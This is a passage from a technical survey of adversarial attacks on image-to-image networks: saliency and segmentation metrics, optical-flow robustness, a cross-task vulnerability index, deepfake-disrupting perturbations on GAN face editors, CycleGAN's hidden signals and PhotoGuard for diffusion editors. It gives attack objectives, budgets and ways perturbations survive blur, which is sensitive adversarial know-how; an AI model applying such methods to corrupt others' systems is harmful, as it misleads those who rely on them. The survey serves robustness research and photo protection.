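The fixation scores are less consistent with one another. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) reports how simple reference maps score on 300 photographs, each viewed by 39 people for two seconds.

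| Predicted map | SIM | CC | NSS | sAUC | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human map, in the limit of infinitely many viewers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.29 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Blob at the centre of the image | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 1.24 |
| Human map for a different image | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 6.12 |
| Chance | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.09 |

An attack that lowers SIM to 0.33 has therefore left the model no better than chance, although 0.33 looks like a third of a perfect score. The last two rows roughly correspond to two kinds of attack. A fully successful targeted attack makes the model return another image's map, while an untargeted attack might wipe out all structure. The targeted attack does about three times as much damage as the untargeted one when measured by KL, but less when measured by CC, NSS or SIM.

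KL reacts this way because it grows very large wherever people looked and the predicted map is close to zero. For a predicted map $P$ and a human map $Q$, Bylinskii and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,Q) = \sum_i Q_i \log\left(\epsilon + \frac{Q_i}{\epsilon + P_i}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a tenth of the human map falls on pixels that the model sets to exactly zero, and each of those pixels holds about 0.00001 of the total. With $\epsilon$ at $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$, the value in their benchmark, these pixels alone add about 2.5 to KL, more than the whole score for chance. With $\epsilon$ at $10^{-7}$, they add less than 0.5. KL figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same constant.

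An attack that only faded the whole saliency map would leave sAUC, CC and NSS unchanged, because sAUC depends only on the order of the map's values, and CC and NSS ignore overall brightness and contrast. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) reports that fixation scores rank the same models very inconsistently. Converting each model's output into the best map for each score removed much of the disagreement, though not all. Readers therefore learn fairly little from a paper that reports only one fixation score after an attack.

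For salient object masks the main trap is size. Wang and colleagues warn that MAE works poorly when the object is small. If an object fills 5% of a photo and an attack erases it from an otherwise perfect mask, MAE rises only from 0 to 0.05. The best models in their survey already have an MAE of about 0.04 on a standard test set without any attack. F-beta catches the failure:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2) \cdot \mathrm{precision} \cdot \mathrm{recall}}{\beta^2 \cdot \mathrm{precision} + \mathrm{recall}}, \qquad \beta^2 = 0.3$$

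Precision is the share of pixels marked salient that really are, recall is the share of truly salient pixels that the model marks, and the 0.3 gives precision more weight. F-beta needs a yes-or-no mask, so researchers first apply a threshold to the model's output. Many report the best result over all thresholds, and by that measure the erased mask still scores only about 0.06, the same as marking the whole photo as salient. Others use a single threshold of twice the map's average value, and Wang and colleagues found that such differences made published figures inconsistent. F-beta ignores pixels correctly marked as background, so the two scores work best together.

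### The correct answer or the model's own

A researcher can compare the attacked output with the ground truth, meaning the correct answer that people or instruments recorded, or with the model's own output on the clean image. For an input $x$, perturbed input $x'$, ground truth $y$ and a true distance $d$, such as the square root of MSE, the triangle inequality limits how far the two can disagree:

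$$\big|\, d(f(x'), y) - d(f(x'), f(x)) \,\big| \;\leq\; d(f(x), y)$$

The right-hand side is the model's error before any attack. The choice hardly matters for an accurate model but can determine the result for a poor one.

Suppose a car moved 6 pixels between two video frames and a model estimates 10. If an attack changes the estimate to 2, the error against the ground truth is still 4 pixels, so the attack seems to have had no effect, even though it moved the estimate 8 pixels from the clean output. If the attack changes the estimate to 6 instead, it moves the output by 4 pixels and makes it correct.

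Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, argue for comparing the attacked output with the clean output, because a score against the ground truth mixes robustness with accuracy. They add that changing the frames also changes the correct answer, usually in an unknown way. They therefore define robustness as the average distance, in pixels, between a network's motion estimates before and after an attack of limited size, and report accuracy separately. On two standard datasets, the ranking by robustness was nearly the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. The estimates of RAFT and GMA, the most accurate of the five networks, changed most under attack, and those of SpyNet, the least accurate, changed least.

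That result also shows a weakness of the clean-output reference. A network that returned the same motion field for every video would be perfectly robust by this definition, as would a translation model that turned every horse photo into the same zebra image. Robustness should therefore be reported alongside accuracy, as Schmalfuss and colleagues recommend.

In other tasks, the available reference varies. For fixation prediction, the human map remains a sensible reference, because a perturbation too faint to notice should hardly change where people look. *Unrevealed Threats* (2024), which studies models that clean up underwater photographs, reports PSNR and SSIM before and after an attack, and both metrics require a reference image. *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2024) compares the estimated depth of the attacked scene with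 the estimate for the same scene without the attack. Unpaired translation has no correct output, so the only reference is the model's output on the clean input.

Some newer models start from random noise and may return a different picture each time they process the same input. When they do, part of the difference between the clean and attacked outputs does not come from the attack. *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (2026), on restoring damaged face photographs, fixes the random seed and runs each model repeatedly on the clean inputs, so that ordinary variation is not mistaken for vulnerability.

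### One index across five tasks

Choi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of image-to-image models, covering 16 models and five tasks. Five of the models enlarge images (super-resolution), three remove noise, one removes blur and one colours black-and-white photos. The rest are CycleGANs that translate between three pairs of domains (apples and oranges, horses and zebras, Van Gogh paintings and photos), which bring the total to 16 if each direction counts separately. The researchers tested noise removal on 68 photographs and colouring on 1,000.

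The experiments used two attacks, each with 50 steps and an L-infinity limit of 8 out of 255. I-FGSM increases the distance between the clean and attacked outputs. The feature disruptive attack (FDA) targets a hidden layer instead of the output, raising activations below the local average and lowering those above it. This flattens the information that later layers depend on. Random noise between −8 and 8 served as a baseline.

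To compare such different tasks, Choi and colleagues defined the vulnerability index (VI):

$$\mathrm{VI} = \frac{Q_i}{Q_o}, \qquad Q_i = \mathrm{PSNR}(x, x + \Delta), \qquad Q_o = \mathrm{PSNR}(f(x), f(x + \Delta))$$

A high $Q_i$ means the perturbation is faint, and a low $Q_o$ means the output changed a lot, so a higher VI means a more vulnerable model. Including the input makes sense because the same limit of 8 damaged the input by clearly different amounts on different models.

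Random noise scored near 1 everywhere, which means inputs and outputs degraded about equally. Both attacks scored well above 1 on most models, but the three denoising models, all versions of a network called DnCNN, were barely affected by either attack, probably because they had learned to remove anything that doesn't belong to the picture, including the perturbation. Models for the other tasks have to fill in missing colour or detail, and this amplifies the perturbation. The deblurring model scored close to 1 under FDA but much higher under I-FGSM, so a test with FDA alone would have made it look robust.

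Models trained with a GAN degraded more. The clearest evidence is from two super-resolution models, SRResNet and SRGAN, which share a network design but differ in training loss. SRGAN, which was trained with a GAN, produced visibly worse images under attack. Choi and colleagues suggest that GAN training teaches a model to create sharp texture, so it sharpens the perturbation too. The deblurring and translation models also use GANs and scored high on degradation, but they perform different tasks, so the GAN may not be the reason.

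Vulnerability also varied with training data. The translation models all share one design, but apples to oranges was the least vulnerable and horses to zebras the most. The apple model mostly finds red regions and recolours them, which gives an attacker less to exploit than a model that has to analyse texture. Choi and colleagues also compared low- and high-frequency perturbations, transfer between models, and several defences.

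The index itself has a flaw that simple arithmetic exposes. Take two attacks that change every input value by the same amount:

| Change to every input value | Input PSNR | Output PSNR | VI | Typical output error (0–255 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.1 dB | 15.05 dB | 2 | 45 |
| 4 | 36.1 dB | 18.05 dB | 2 | 32 |

Both attacks have a VI of 2, but the first produces an output error about 40% larger. The second amplifies its perturbation by a factor of 8, compared with 5.6 for the first. VI is a ratio of two logarithms, which has no simple physical meaning, so it measures neither output error nor amplification.

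VI also changes with the budget for the same reason, even when the model's behaviour doesn't. For a model that always makes the error four times larger, VI is 1.33 for a change of 1, 1.50 for a change of 4, 1.67 for a change of 8 and 2.0 for a change of 16. VIs are therefore comparable only at the same budget, and an average across budgets would mean little. Choi and colleagues also plot input PSNR against output PSNR for six budgets from 1 to 32, and those curves are more informative than VI.

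They also built a version of the index from SSIM, dividing the input's SSIM by the output's. The overall pattern was similar, but the translation models looked more vulnerable than the super-resolution models by PSNR and less vulnerable by SSIM. The attacks changed more pixel values in the translated pictures, but much of that change replaced one plausible texture with another, while the enlarged pictures filled with noise. Which kind of model is more vulnerable depends on whether a convincing but different zebra counts as damage. A person might not notice anything wrong, but the change might affect software that relies on the original zebra.

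### What a trustworthy test needs

An attack can show that a model is vulnerable, but a failed attack doesn't show that the model is robust, since a stronger one might succeed. The reliability of a robustness figure therefore depends on how thorough the search for attacks was.

A fair comparison of attacks requires at least equal budgets, which a shared limit doesn't guarantee. One attack may change nearly every pixel by the maximum allowed while another changes most pixels by much less. Schmalfuss and colleagues faced this problem when they compared I-FGSM, which has an L-infinity limit, with their own attack, which limits the L2 norm (based on the sum of squared changes). They measured both perturbations by their L2 norm and compared the attacks over a range of sizes. Their attack came closer to its target on all five networks at every size.

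They also explain why I-FGSM did worse. A common setup divides the budget by the number of steps to get the step size. A pixel value can then reach the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign in every step, and only at the last step, which leaves no steps to refine the perturbation near the limit. Choi and colleagues used this setup, with 50 steps of 0.16 each, so their 16 models may be more vulnerable than the reported results show. Their published formula also starts from the clean image, where the gradient of the distance is undefined. The attack clearly worked, so their code must treat the first step differently, in a way the formula doesn't include.

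Testing an attack with only one loss is rarely enough. Schmalfuss and colleagues attacked the optical flow model RAFT, trying to make it predict no motion anywhere. Using average distance as the loss brought the estimate to within 3.5 pixels of the target, and squared distance brought it to within 7.5. Cosine similarity, which earlier attacks on optical flow had used, left it 32.4 pixels away. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two motions, and zero motion has no direction, so the attack made no progress.

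The most thorough evidence comes from segmentation. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks on models that earlier papers had reported as robust, with a perturbation limit of 8 out of 255, and kept the most damaging result for each image. One PSPNet, trained with an earlier adversarial method called DDC-AT, labelled 91.4% of pixels correctly on clean PASCAL VOC images and 0.00% under attack. Every model trained on half clean and half perturbed images failed in this way. No single attack was best against every model.

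A related case suggests that measured robustness can depend heavily on the choice of attack. According to Croce and colleagues, a PSPNet trained with SegPGD had a reported mIoU of 17.0% after 100 steps of SegPGD. Nobody had released that model, so Halmosi and colleagues trained their own with the original code and measured 0.02% under stronger attacks. But their copy was also much less accurate on clean images, at 51.6% against 74.5%, so the stronger attacks may not explain the whole gap.

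They also found that pixel accuracy can hide failures. A PSPNet trained only on perturbed images kept 39% accuracy under attack, but only 8% when they left out background pixels. mIoU can hide failures too, because it is usually computed by pooling the pixels of each class over the whole test set. Suppose a car fills 40,000 pixels in one photo and 400 in another, and an attack leaves the large car intact but erases the small one. The pooled score for cars is 99%, while the average of the two photos is 50%. Halmosi and colleagues computed the average per image and found that even the models from Croce and colleagues, the most robust they tested by pixel accuracy, were vulnerable, mainly on small objects. MAE on salient object masks can also hide failures on small objects.

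To combine several attacks, testers measuring pixel accuracy can keep the worst result for each image. Pooled mIoU depends on all the images, so the worst choice for one image depends on the choices for the others. Croce and colleagues start with the best single attack, then go through the images in random order and switch an image's attack whenever that lowers the pooled mIoU. This search usually settles within 5 to 10 rounds.

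Finally, a defence should be tested against an attacker who knows about it. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that shifts the input by a few pixels in several directions, realigns the resulting features and averages them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images for classification, this raised an adversarially trained model's accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 46.4% to 55.2%. When the attacker could compute gradients through every shifted copy, accuracy fell to 52.4%, so about a third of the gain had depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

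Some defences also block gradients without removing the vulnerability, a problem called gradient masking. Gradient attacks then fail, however many steps they take. For this reason, AutoAttack, the standard test suite for classifiers, includes a black-box attack that needs no gradients. Croce and colleagues warn that their own suite has no such attack, so it could overrate a defence that masks gradients.

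### Shared benchmarks

Segmentation has the strongest shared tests. Croce and colleagues' suite, SEA, combines their three attacks at 300 steps each. They tried 500 steps and found the gain too small to justify the extra computation. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) covers many more segmentation models on three datasets, but attacks them with PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. SEA was stronger than SegPGD and CosPGD on nearly every model Croce and colleagues tested, so the SemSegBench scores probably overstate robustness.

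For stereo depth, the estimation of distance from two side-by-side cameras, *DispBench* (2025) runs FGSM, PGD, CosPGD and AutoPGD on two datasets and stores the results so that researchers can look up a model without repeating the attacks. It also tests synthetic corruptions, such as blur, that no attacker has optimised. Optical flow has several benchmarks that measure different things. According to *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024), FlowBench includes both adversarial attacks and corruptions, while RobustSpring applies corruptions to rendered video. A model that withstands corruptions may still fail against an attacker.

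Image translation appears to have nothing comparable as of late 2026. The comparison by Choi and colleagues comes closest, with one budget and one index across tasks, but it tested older models with two attacks and took no outside entries. Image restoration has separate studies and attacks for removing rain, haze and reflections. The 2026 study of face restoration is a step towards a standard, because it tests several existing models with one attack protocol on the same 3,000 images. But each model keeps its own settings, and one runs 50 sampling steps per image while another needs only four network evaluations.

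For saliency, the nearest equivalents are also single studies. Wang and colleagues describe their 2019 experiments as the first adversarial tests of salient object models and offer them as baselines for later work. They built a set of 1,800 photos, 300 from each of six datasets, labeled for difficulties such as small objects and cluttered backgrounds. A later benchmark could reuse that set to find which kinds of photo the models fail on first. In fixation prediction, Borji and colleagues attacked five networks and their variants, all trained on SALICON. Untargeted attacks on the same photo produced completely different output maps depending on whether the loss was KL, CC or L1, so a standard test for fixation models would need several losses as well as several scores.

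## How are image translation networks attacked?

Most work on attacking image translation networks began as an attempt to protect people. In 2019 an app called DeepNude turned ordinary photos of people into realistic nude images. Its creator soon withdrew it, but the source code was already public, and anyone could build a copy with pix2pix, pix2pixHD or CycleGAN. In 2020 two groups proposed the same countermeasure, in which the owner of a photo adds a faint adversarial perturbation before posting it so that the translation fails. The "attacker" in this work is therefore usually the person in the photo, defending against a harmful network.

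The networks in these studies are GANs, and some are quite old. CycleGAN is still a standard component of applied systems, according to *Where the Cost Falls* (2026).

### Undoing the edit or wrecking it

Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Disrupting Image-Translation-Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks*, proposed two goals. For a network $G$, a photo $x$ and a perturbed photo $x^*$, they are

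$$\text{Nullifying:}\;\; \min_{x^*} \|G(x^*) - x\|_2^2 \qquad\quad \text{Distorting:}\;\; \max_{x^*} \|G(x^*) - G(x)\|_2^2$$

with the same limit on the change to each pixel, $\|x^* - x\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$.

Suppose the network turns black hair blond. After a nullifying attack, the output still shows the person with black hair, and the background usually looks natural because the network smooths the perturbation away. This suits someone who wants the true picture to survive. A distorting attack produces a blurred, disfigured face that nobody would take for a real portrait, which suits someone who wants the editing to be obvious. However, the damage may fall mostly on the background, which the person misusing the photo can crop out.

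The nullifying attack is a targeted attack that uses the photo itself as the guide image, so it can start from the clean photo. The distorting attack needs PGD's random start.

As an alternative, Yeh and colleagues tried attacking through the GAN's discriminator, much as attacks on classifiers reuse the training loss, but this had little effect. By the end of training, a discriminator's gradient reflects only the subtle differences between real pictures and very realistic fakes. They then trained a second discriminator to tell unedited faces from edited ones. On a network that turns smiles into frowns, attacking through it kept the smile but left oily, iridescent spots on the face.

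Yeh and colleagues trained four CycleGANs on celebrity photos, to remove a smile, lighten hair, remove hair and add glasses. They also trained a pix2pix and a pix2pixHD that recolour hair by masking it out and then filling it in. Both attacks worked on all six systems. But the perturbation budget was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51 out of 255, which is more than six times the limit that Choi and colleagues used, so these results are little evidence about perturbations too faint to notice.

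They also tried 100 budgets between 0 and 0.5. The damage from the distorting attack grew with the budget and then levelled off, while the effect of the nullifying attack changed abruptly and differently on each network. The smile network alters only a small part of the face, so a small perturbation was enough to undo the edit, and larger ones overshot. When they passed a nullified picture through the smile network four times in a row, the smile remained, although small flaws built up.

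To compare the attacks, they defined a distortion score:

$$s_{dist} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{\log L(G(x^*) - G(x))}{\log L(x^* - x)} - 1\right)$$

Here $L$ is the squared distance. Like the vulnerability index, the score is a ratio of logarithms. It gives sensible results only if $L$ sums the error over all pixels, which makes the score depend on image size. An average squared change of 0.01 at the input and 0.1 at the output gives a score of 0.30 for a 256×256 colour image and 0.26 for a 512×512 one. Their pix2pixHD ran at the larger size, so its scores aren't comparable with the others.

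### How much damage counts as success

Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, defined the problem more generally as pushing the output towards or away from any reference image $r$. They compared several references on StarGAN, a single network that can change a face's hair colour, gender or age. I-FGSM worked best when it pushed the output away from the clean output, with an average distance of 1.574. Pushing away from the input photo reached 1.444 and took one fewer run of the network. Pushing towards a white, random or black image reached only 0.694, 0.532 and 0.335 respectively.

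They counted an image as disrupted if this distance was at least 0.05, a threshold they chose by looking at damaged StarGAN outputs. They call the distance $L^2$, but the published numbers fit only a mean squared error on a scale from −1 to 1. On that scale, 0.05 means a typical change of about 29 brightness levels out of 255. Their usual budget is also 0.05, which is about 6 levels.

The main test gave I-FGSM 20 steps of 0.01.

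| Network and task | Disrupted by FGSM | Disrupted by I-FGSM | Average distance, I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN, face attributes | 100% | 100% | 1.525 |
| pix2pixHD, labels to street photos | 96% | 100% | 1.110 |
| CycleGAN, photos to Monet | 22% | 100% | 0.802 |
| CycleGAN, zebras to horses | 21% | 100% | 0.242 |
| GANimation, facial expressions | 0% | 34.9% | 0.046 |
| GANimation, budget doubled to 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.9% | 0.098 |

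PGD did about as well as I-FGSM. FGSM should have had no effect when started from the clean image, so the code presumably starts from a slightly altered copy.

GANimation was the hardest to disrupt. It produces a new colour image and a mask marking which parts of the photo to replace, and keeps the rest, which probably limits how far damage can spread. The threshold may also understate the damage, because the score is averaged over the whole image. An attack that shifts every value in 4% of the image, such as the mouth, by half the full brightness range scores 0.04 and counts as a failure.

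### Attacking without knowing the edit

A face editor takes a condition $c$ as well as a photo, such as "blond" or "smiling". GANimation's conditions are 80 facial movements called action units. People protecting their photos can't know which edit someone will choose, and a perturbation computed for one condition may fail for another. Ruiz and colleagues therefore optimise over all of them:

$$\min_{\eta} \sum_c L\big(G(x + \eta, c),\, r\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\eta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

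For a distorting attack, $L$ is the negative of the distance. The iterative version of the attack uses one condition per step and cycles through the list, while the joint version sums the losses for all conditions at every step. With 80 action units, a joint step takes about 80 times as much computation as an iterative one.

They tested both on GANimation with a budget of 0.05 and 80 steps, first to distort the output and then to nullify the edit. For nullifying, a smaller distance from the original photo is better.

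| Condition used to compute the perturbation | Distorting: images disrupted | Nullifying: distance from original photo |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong one | 45.7% | 0.000309 |
| All, one per step | 75.6% | 0.000080 |
| All, at every step | 53.8% | 0.000017 |
| The correct one | 68.7% | 0.000047 |
| No perturbation | n/a | 0.0215 |

Cycling through the conditions disrupted more images than knowing the correct one, which the paper doesn't explain. In the nullifying attacks, even a perturbation for the wrong condition brought the output about 70 times closer to the original photo. Unlike distorting, nullifying has the same target for every condition, the unedited photo, so progress against one edit tends to help against the rest. Yeh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they computed one perturbation against all four of their CycleGANs. Nullifying still worked on each, but the distortions were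 milder, apparently because the networks pushed the perturbation in different directions.

Summing over conditions is impossible when the list has no end. StyleCLIP, a later GAN-based editor, accepts any text description. Shim and Yoon (2023), in *LEAT*, computed a perturbation against five known edits and found that, for edits outside the five, it mainly made minor changes to the background. Their solution uses the fact that many editors work in two stages, $G(E(x), c)$. The encoder $E$ summarises the photo, and only the second stage uses the condition. They attack the encoder alone:

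$$\max_\eta \; L\big(E(x),\, E(x + \eta)\big) \quad \text{subject to } \|\eta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon$$

This feature-space attack needs no condition, and it is faster because it never generates an output image. However, it may damage the output's pixels less. When Ruiz and colleagues applied an older feature-space attack to each layer of StarGAN, the best layer gave a distance of 0.817, versus 1.365 for attacking the output directly.

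### Surviving blur

Someone editing a photo with an image translation network can blur it slightly first, which removes much of a fine perturbation and may barely affect the edit. If the person protecting the photo knows the exact blur, they can include it in the gradient calculation. Against StarGAN with a known Gaussian blur, 10 steps of I-FGSM still disrupted 89.6% of images, though the average distance fell from 1.011 to 0.138. An ordinary perturbation did much worse against an unknown blur.

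Ruiz and colleagues' "spread-spectrum" attack cycles through $K$ blurs of different types and strengths, one per step:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{x_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} L(G(f_k(x_t)),\, r)\big)\big\}$$

Here $f_k$ is the blur used at that step. (The published formula blurs the network's output, but the defence described in the text blurs its input, so the formula here does too.) The attacker can instead average the loss over all $K$ blurs at every step, which takes about $K$ times as long. The two methods performed similarly, though cycling did better against strong Gaussian blur and averaging did better against box blur, which replaces each pixel with the unweighted average of its neighbours.

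### Results from 2025 and 2026

The most complete recent comparison comes from Baek, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation*, who ran seven protection methods against eight face generators. Besides pixel distance, they measure how far the result drifts from the original person's identity. With $d$ as the distance between two faces according to a face recognition network, the score is

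$$1 - \frac{d(x, G(x))}{d(x, G(x^*))}$$

A score of 0 means the attack added nothing to the identity change the generator causes anyway, and 0.5 means the attack doubled that change. The table covers four GAN-based generators. SimSwap and BlendFace put one person's face into another's picture.

| Network | Pixel distance: PGD | Pixel distance: Ruiz | Pixel distance: encoder attack | Identity: PGD | Identity: Ruiz | Identity: encoder attack |
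|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGAN | 1.372 | 0.300 | 0.096 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| StyleCLIP | 5.409 | 0.331 | 0.212 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| SimSwap | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| BlendFace | 0.059 | 0.023 | 0.004 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

PGD produced the largest pixel distances on all four networks, but the encoder attack hid the person's identity better on three. A protection method can therefore fail a pixel threshold and still hide the person's identity. For example, NullSwap, which does not use the generator's parameters, changed StyleCLIP's output by only 0.011 but still had an identity score of 0.57.

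Ruiz and colleagues' attack was weaker than PGD throughout, but it kept more of its effect after JPEG compression, blur and noise. It kept 85% on StarGAN and 99% on SimSwap, compared with 70% and 73% for PGD. All the pixel-based attacks lost most of their effect on the two diffusion-based face swappers in the benchmark.

The table also shows that StarGAN is unrepresentative. PGD moved its output about 30 times as far as SimSwap's, yet most studies of this kind include StarGAN and some rely on it heavily. Ruiz and colleagues' 0.05 threshold is still in use, for instance in *Defending Deepfake via Texture Feature Perturbation* (2025). One method compared there disrupted every StarGAN image but only 0.07% of images from AttGAN, another face editor. The best method reached 100% on StarGAN, 93% on StarGAN-V2, 65% on HiSD and 51% on AttGAN. In *Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection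 for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* (2026), an earlier method with full access to each network disrupted 100% of images from StarGAN, 91.5% from SimSwap, 89.2% from AttGAN and 70.0% from HiSD, so full access doesn't guarantee success, even on GANs. *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Defense* (2025) describes the trade-off between disrupting the edit and hiding the perturbation as unresolved.

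### Perturbing street scenes

In *Deceiving Image-to-Image Translation Networks for Autonomous Driving with Adversarial Perturbations*, Wang, Cho and Yoon (2020) worried that faulty scenes from translation networks could mislead self-driving cars, since developers use these networks to generate training scenes. They tested pix2pix on matched pairs of label maps and street photos, and CycleGAN on unpaired street scenes and on horses and zebras. They mostly assumed the attacker had no access to the translation network, and tried three kinds of perturbation.

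One attack computes a universal perturbation on an image classifier and adds it to the translation network's inputs. Clean pix2pix outputs had an LPIPS distance of 0.32 from the real photos. LPIPS compares network features and roughly tracks how different two pictures look to a person. Perturbing the label maps raised the distance to between 0.41 and 0.51. Perturbing the training photos did more harm, with distances of 0.44 to 0.60, but that requires access to the training data.

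The second kind of attack shifts pixels slightly, by an amount that varies across the image, without changing their values. On Isola and colleagues' labelling test, shifts of up to one pixel cut per-pixel accuracy from 0.66 to 0.37, and shifts of up to four pixels cut it to 0.30. Tiny shifts also sometimes made CycleGAN output a horse instead of a zebra.

Wang and colleagues call the third kind "quasi-physical" because it imitates a change in camera position. They rotated the input by up to 3.5 degrees, shrank it to 95% or 85% of its size and moved it by 10 or 20 pixels. Cars and pedestrians vanished from the generated streets, and a 2-degree rotation was enough to stop CycleGAN from changing the animal. However, rotating a label map also rotates the correct answer, so comparing the output with the original photo counts the rotation itself as damage. The transformations also left black borders,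 which probably did not appear in the training data.

On horses and zebras, they also found that the outputs looked least natural when the limit $\xi$ on the universal perturbation was 500. LPIPS fell at higher limits, which they interpret as translation failing beyond this threshold. This is hard to accept if pixel values run from 0 to 255, because no value can then change by more than 255, and limits of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 all allow the same perturbations. In their measurements, the perturbed inputs were about equally far from the clean ones at every limit from 500 up, so the peak may just be variation between runs.

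### Why small changes grow

Random noise barely affects these networks, but an optimised perturbation can change the output much more than the input. In Ruiz and colleagues' main test, no input value changed by more than 0.05, while the typical output change was about 0.5 for the zebra CycleGAN, 1.05 for pix2pixHD and 1.2 for StarGAN, or roughly 10, 21 and 25 times that limit.

The linear effect that Goodfellow and colleagues described partly explains why image translation networks are vulnerable, but it also applies to denoising networks, which resist attack. Choi and colleagues attribute that resistance to denoising networks not having to invent missing detail. The ranking in Ruiz and colleagues' table roughly fits this explanation. A street photo made from a label map is almost entirely invented texture, while turning a zebra into a horse mainly removes stripes. The comparison is loose,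 since the networks also differ in design and training data.

CycleGAN's training objective creates a further weakness. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photos and 1,000 street maps. $G$ turns photos into maps, $F$ turns maps back into photos, and the cycle loss requires $F(G(x))$ to match the original photo $x$. Many different photos correspond to the same map, so a plain map can't contain enough information to recover the original photo. Yet the reconstructions were nearly perfect. Black dots on a white roof were reproduced exactly, although that part of the map looked solid grey.

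$G$ had learned to hide the missing detail in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal. Random noise with a standard deviation of only 3 levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction almost as badly as much stronger noise did, and saving the map as a JPEG also ruined it. Smooth noise, which varies slowly across the image, had little effect. *Asymmetric GAN for Unpaired Image-to-image Translation* (2019) reports that small shifts and changes of scale also spoil CycleGAN's reconstructions.

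### Hidden signals are a different thing from attacks

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, call this behaviour a "self-adversarial attack", although there is no attacker. One network produces the signal during training, and the signal improves the other network's reconstruction. An adversarial perturbation comes from outside after training and makes the output worse. Random noise ruins a reconstruction by erasing the hidden signal, but an ordinary photo contains no such signal to erase.

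The two are connected through the mathematics. Chu and colleagues showed that, for any target photo $x^*$, gradient descent can find a map that produces it:

$$y^* = \arg\min_y \|F(y) - x^*\|$$

The search started from an unrelated map, and the result looked identical to that map. The cycle loss has the same form as the search objective, with $G$ supplying the map, so training amounts to repeatedly attacking $F$ while adjusting $F$ so that the attack succeeds. As training continued, $F$ became more vulnerable, and smaller perturbations were enough to produce a convincing result.

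This can't be the full explanation, because pix2pixHD has no cycle loss and was damaged more than the zebra CycleGAN. The effect should also be strongest when the input domain has less detail than the output, as with maps and photos. But Bashkirova and colleagues found the same hiding in two other translation systems, UNIT and MUNIT with an added cycle loss, and in a task that swaps one animated actor for another, where neither side has more detail. In one example from a video game, CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, then reconstructed the car perfectly from the wrong labels.

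Two changes to training reduced sensitivity to random noise. The first adds random noise to the translated image before reconstruction, which makes the hidden signal unreliable. The second adds a discriminator that receives a photo and its reconstruction in random order and learns to pick the fake. On the video game scenes, measured sensitivity fell from 447 to 94 with the first change and to 213 with the second, and the translations became slightly more accurate. On aerial photos and maps, it fell only from 251 to 222 and 235, respectively. None of these tests used an optimised perturbation, so they don't show how well either network would resist an actual attack.

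## Do these attacks work on today's diffusion-based image editors?

Most AI image editors now use diffusion models instead of GANs, and users describe the change they want in words. As with GAN face editors, most attackers are photo owners trying to protect their pictures. Their perturbations can block most edits if the owner has access to the model used for the edit, but often fail if someone compresses the photo or edits it with an unrelated model.

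To edit a photo, a latent diffusion model first uses an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ to compress it into a smaller grid of numbers, called the latent, and adds random noise. The noise hides some of the original detail, which lets the network replace it with something new. A denoising network then removes the noise over many steps, following the text instruction at each one, and a decoder turns the result into a picture. A perturbation can target the encoder, so that denoising starts from a misleading latent, or the whole process, so that the final picture comes out wrong. Attacking the whole process takes far more memory because it needs gradients through every denoising step, which requires storing intermediate values for each one.

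### PhotoGuard

Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, tried both routes in a tool called PhotoGuard:

$$\delta_{\text{encoder}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \|\mathcal{E}(x + \delta) - z_{\text{targ}}\|_2^2 \qquad\quad \delta_{\text{diffusion}} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \|f(x + \delta) - x_{\text{targ}}\|_2^2$$

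Here $f$ is the whole editor, $z_{\text{targ}}$ is the latent of a guide image, and $x_{\text{targ}}$ is the image the photo's owner wants the editor to produce. Either image can be plain grey. Both attacks are targeted. After the encoder attack, the photo looks normal to a person, but its latent resembles that of the guide image.

The tests used Stable Diffusion v1.5, with a budget of 16 out of 255 and 200 steps of PGD. In one example, the instruction was to turn a photo of two men watching tennis into a wedding picture. After the encoder attack, the output had visible flaws but still showed two men in wedding suits, because the text still guided the denoising. After the diffusion attack, the suits were gone. Gradients through the full diffusion process did not fit on a GPU with 40 GB of memory, so the diffusion attack used only a few denoising steps.

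Across 60 edits, the PSNR between edits of the protected photos and edits of the originals was 14.9 dB for the encoder attack and 13.6 dB for the diffusion attack, or typical errors of about 46 and 53 brightness levels. Random noise of the same strength gave 19.2 dB, or 28 levels, so even a harmless change to the input noticeably alters a diffusion edit.

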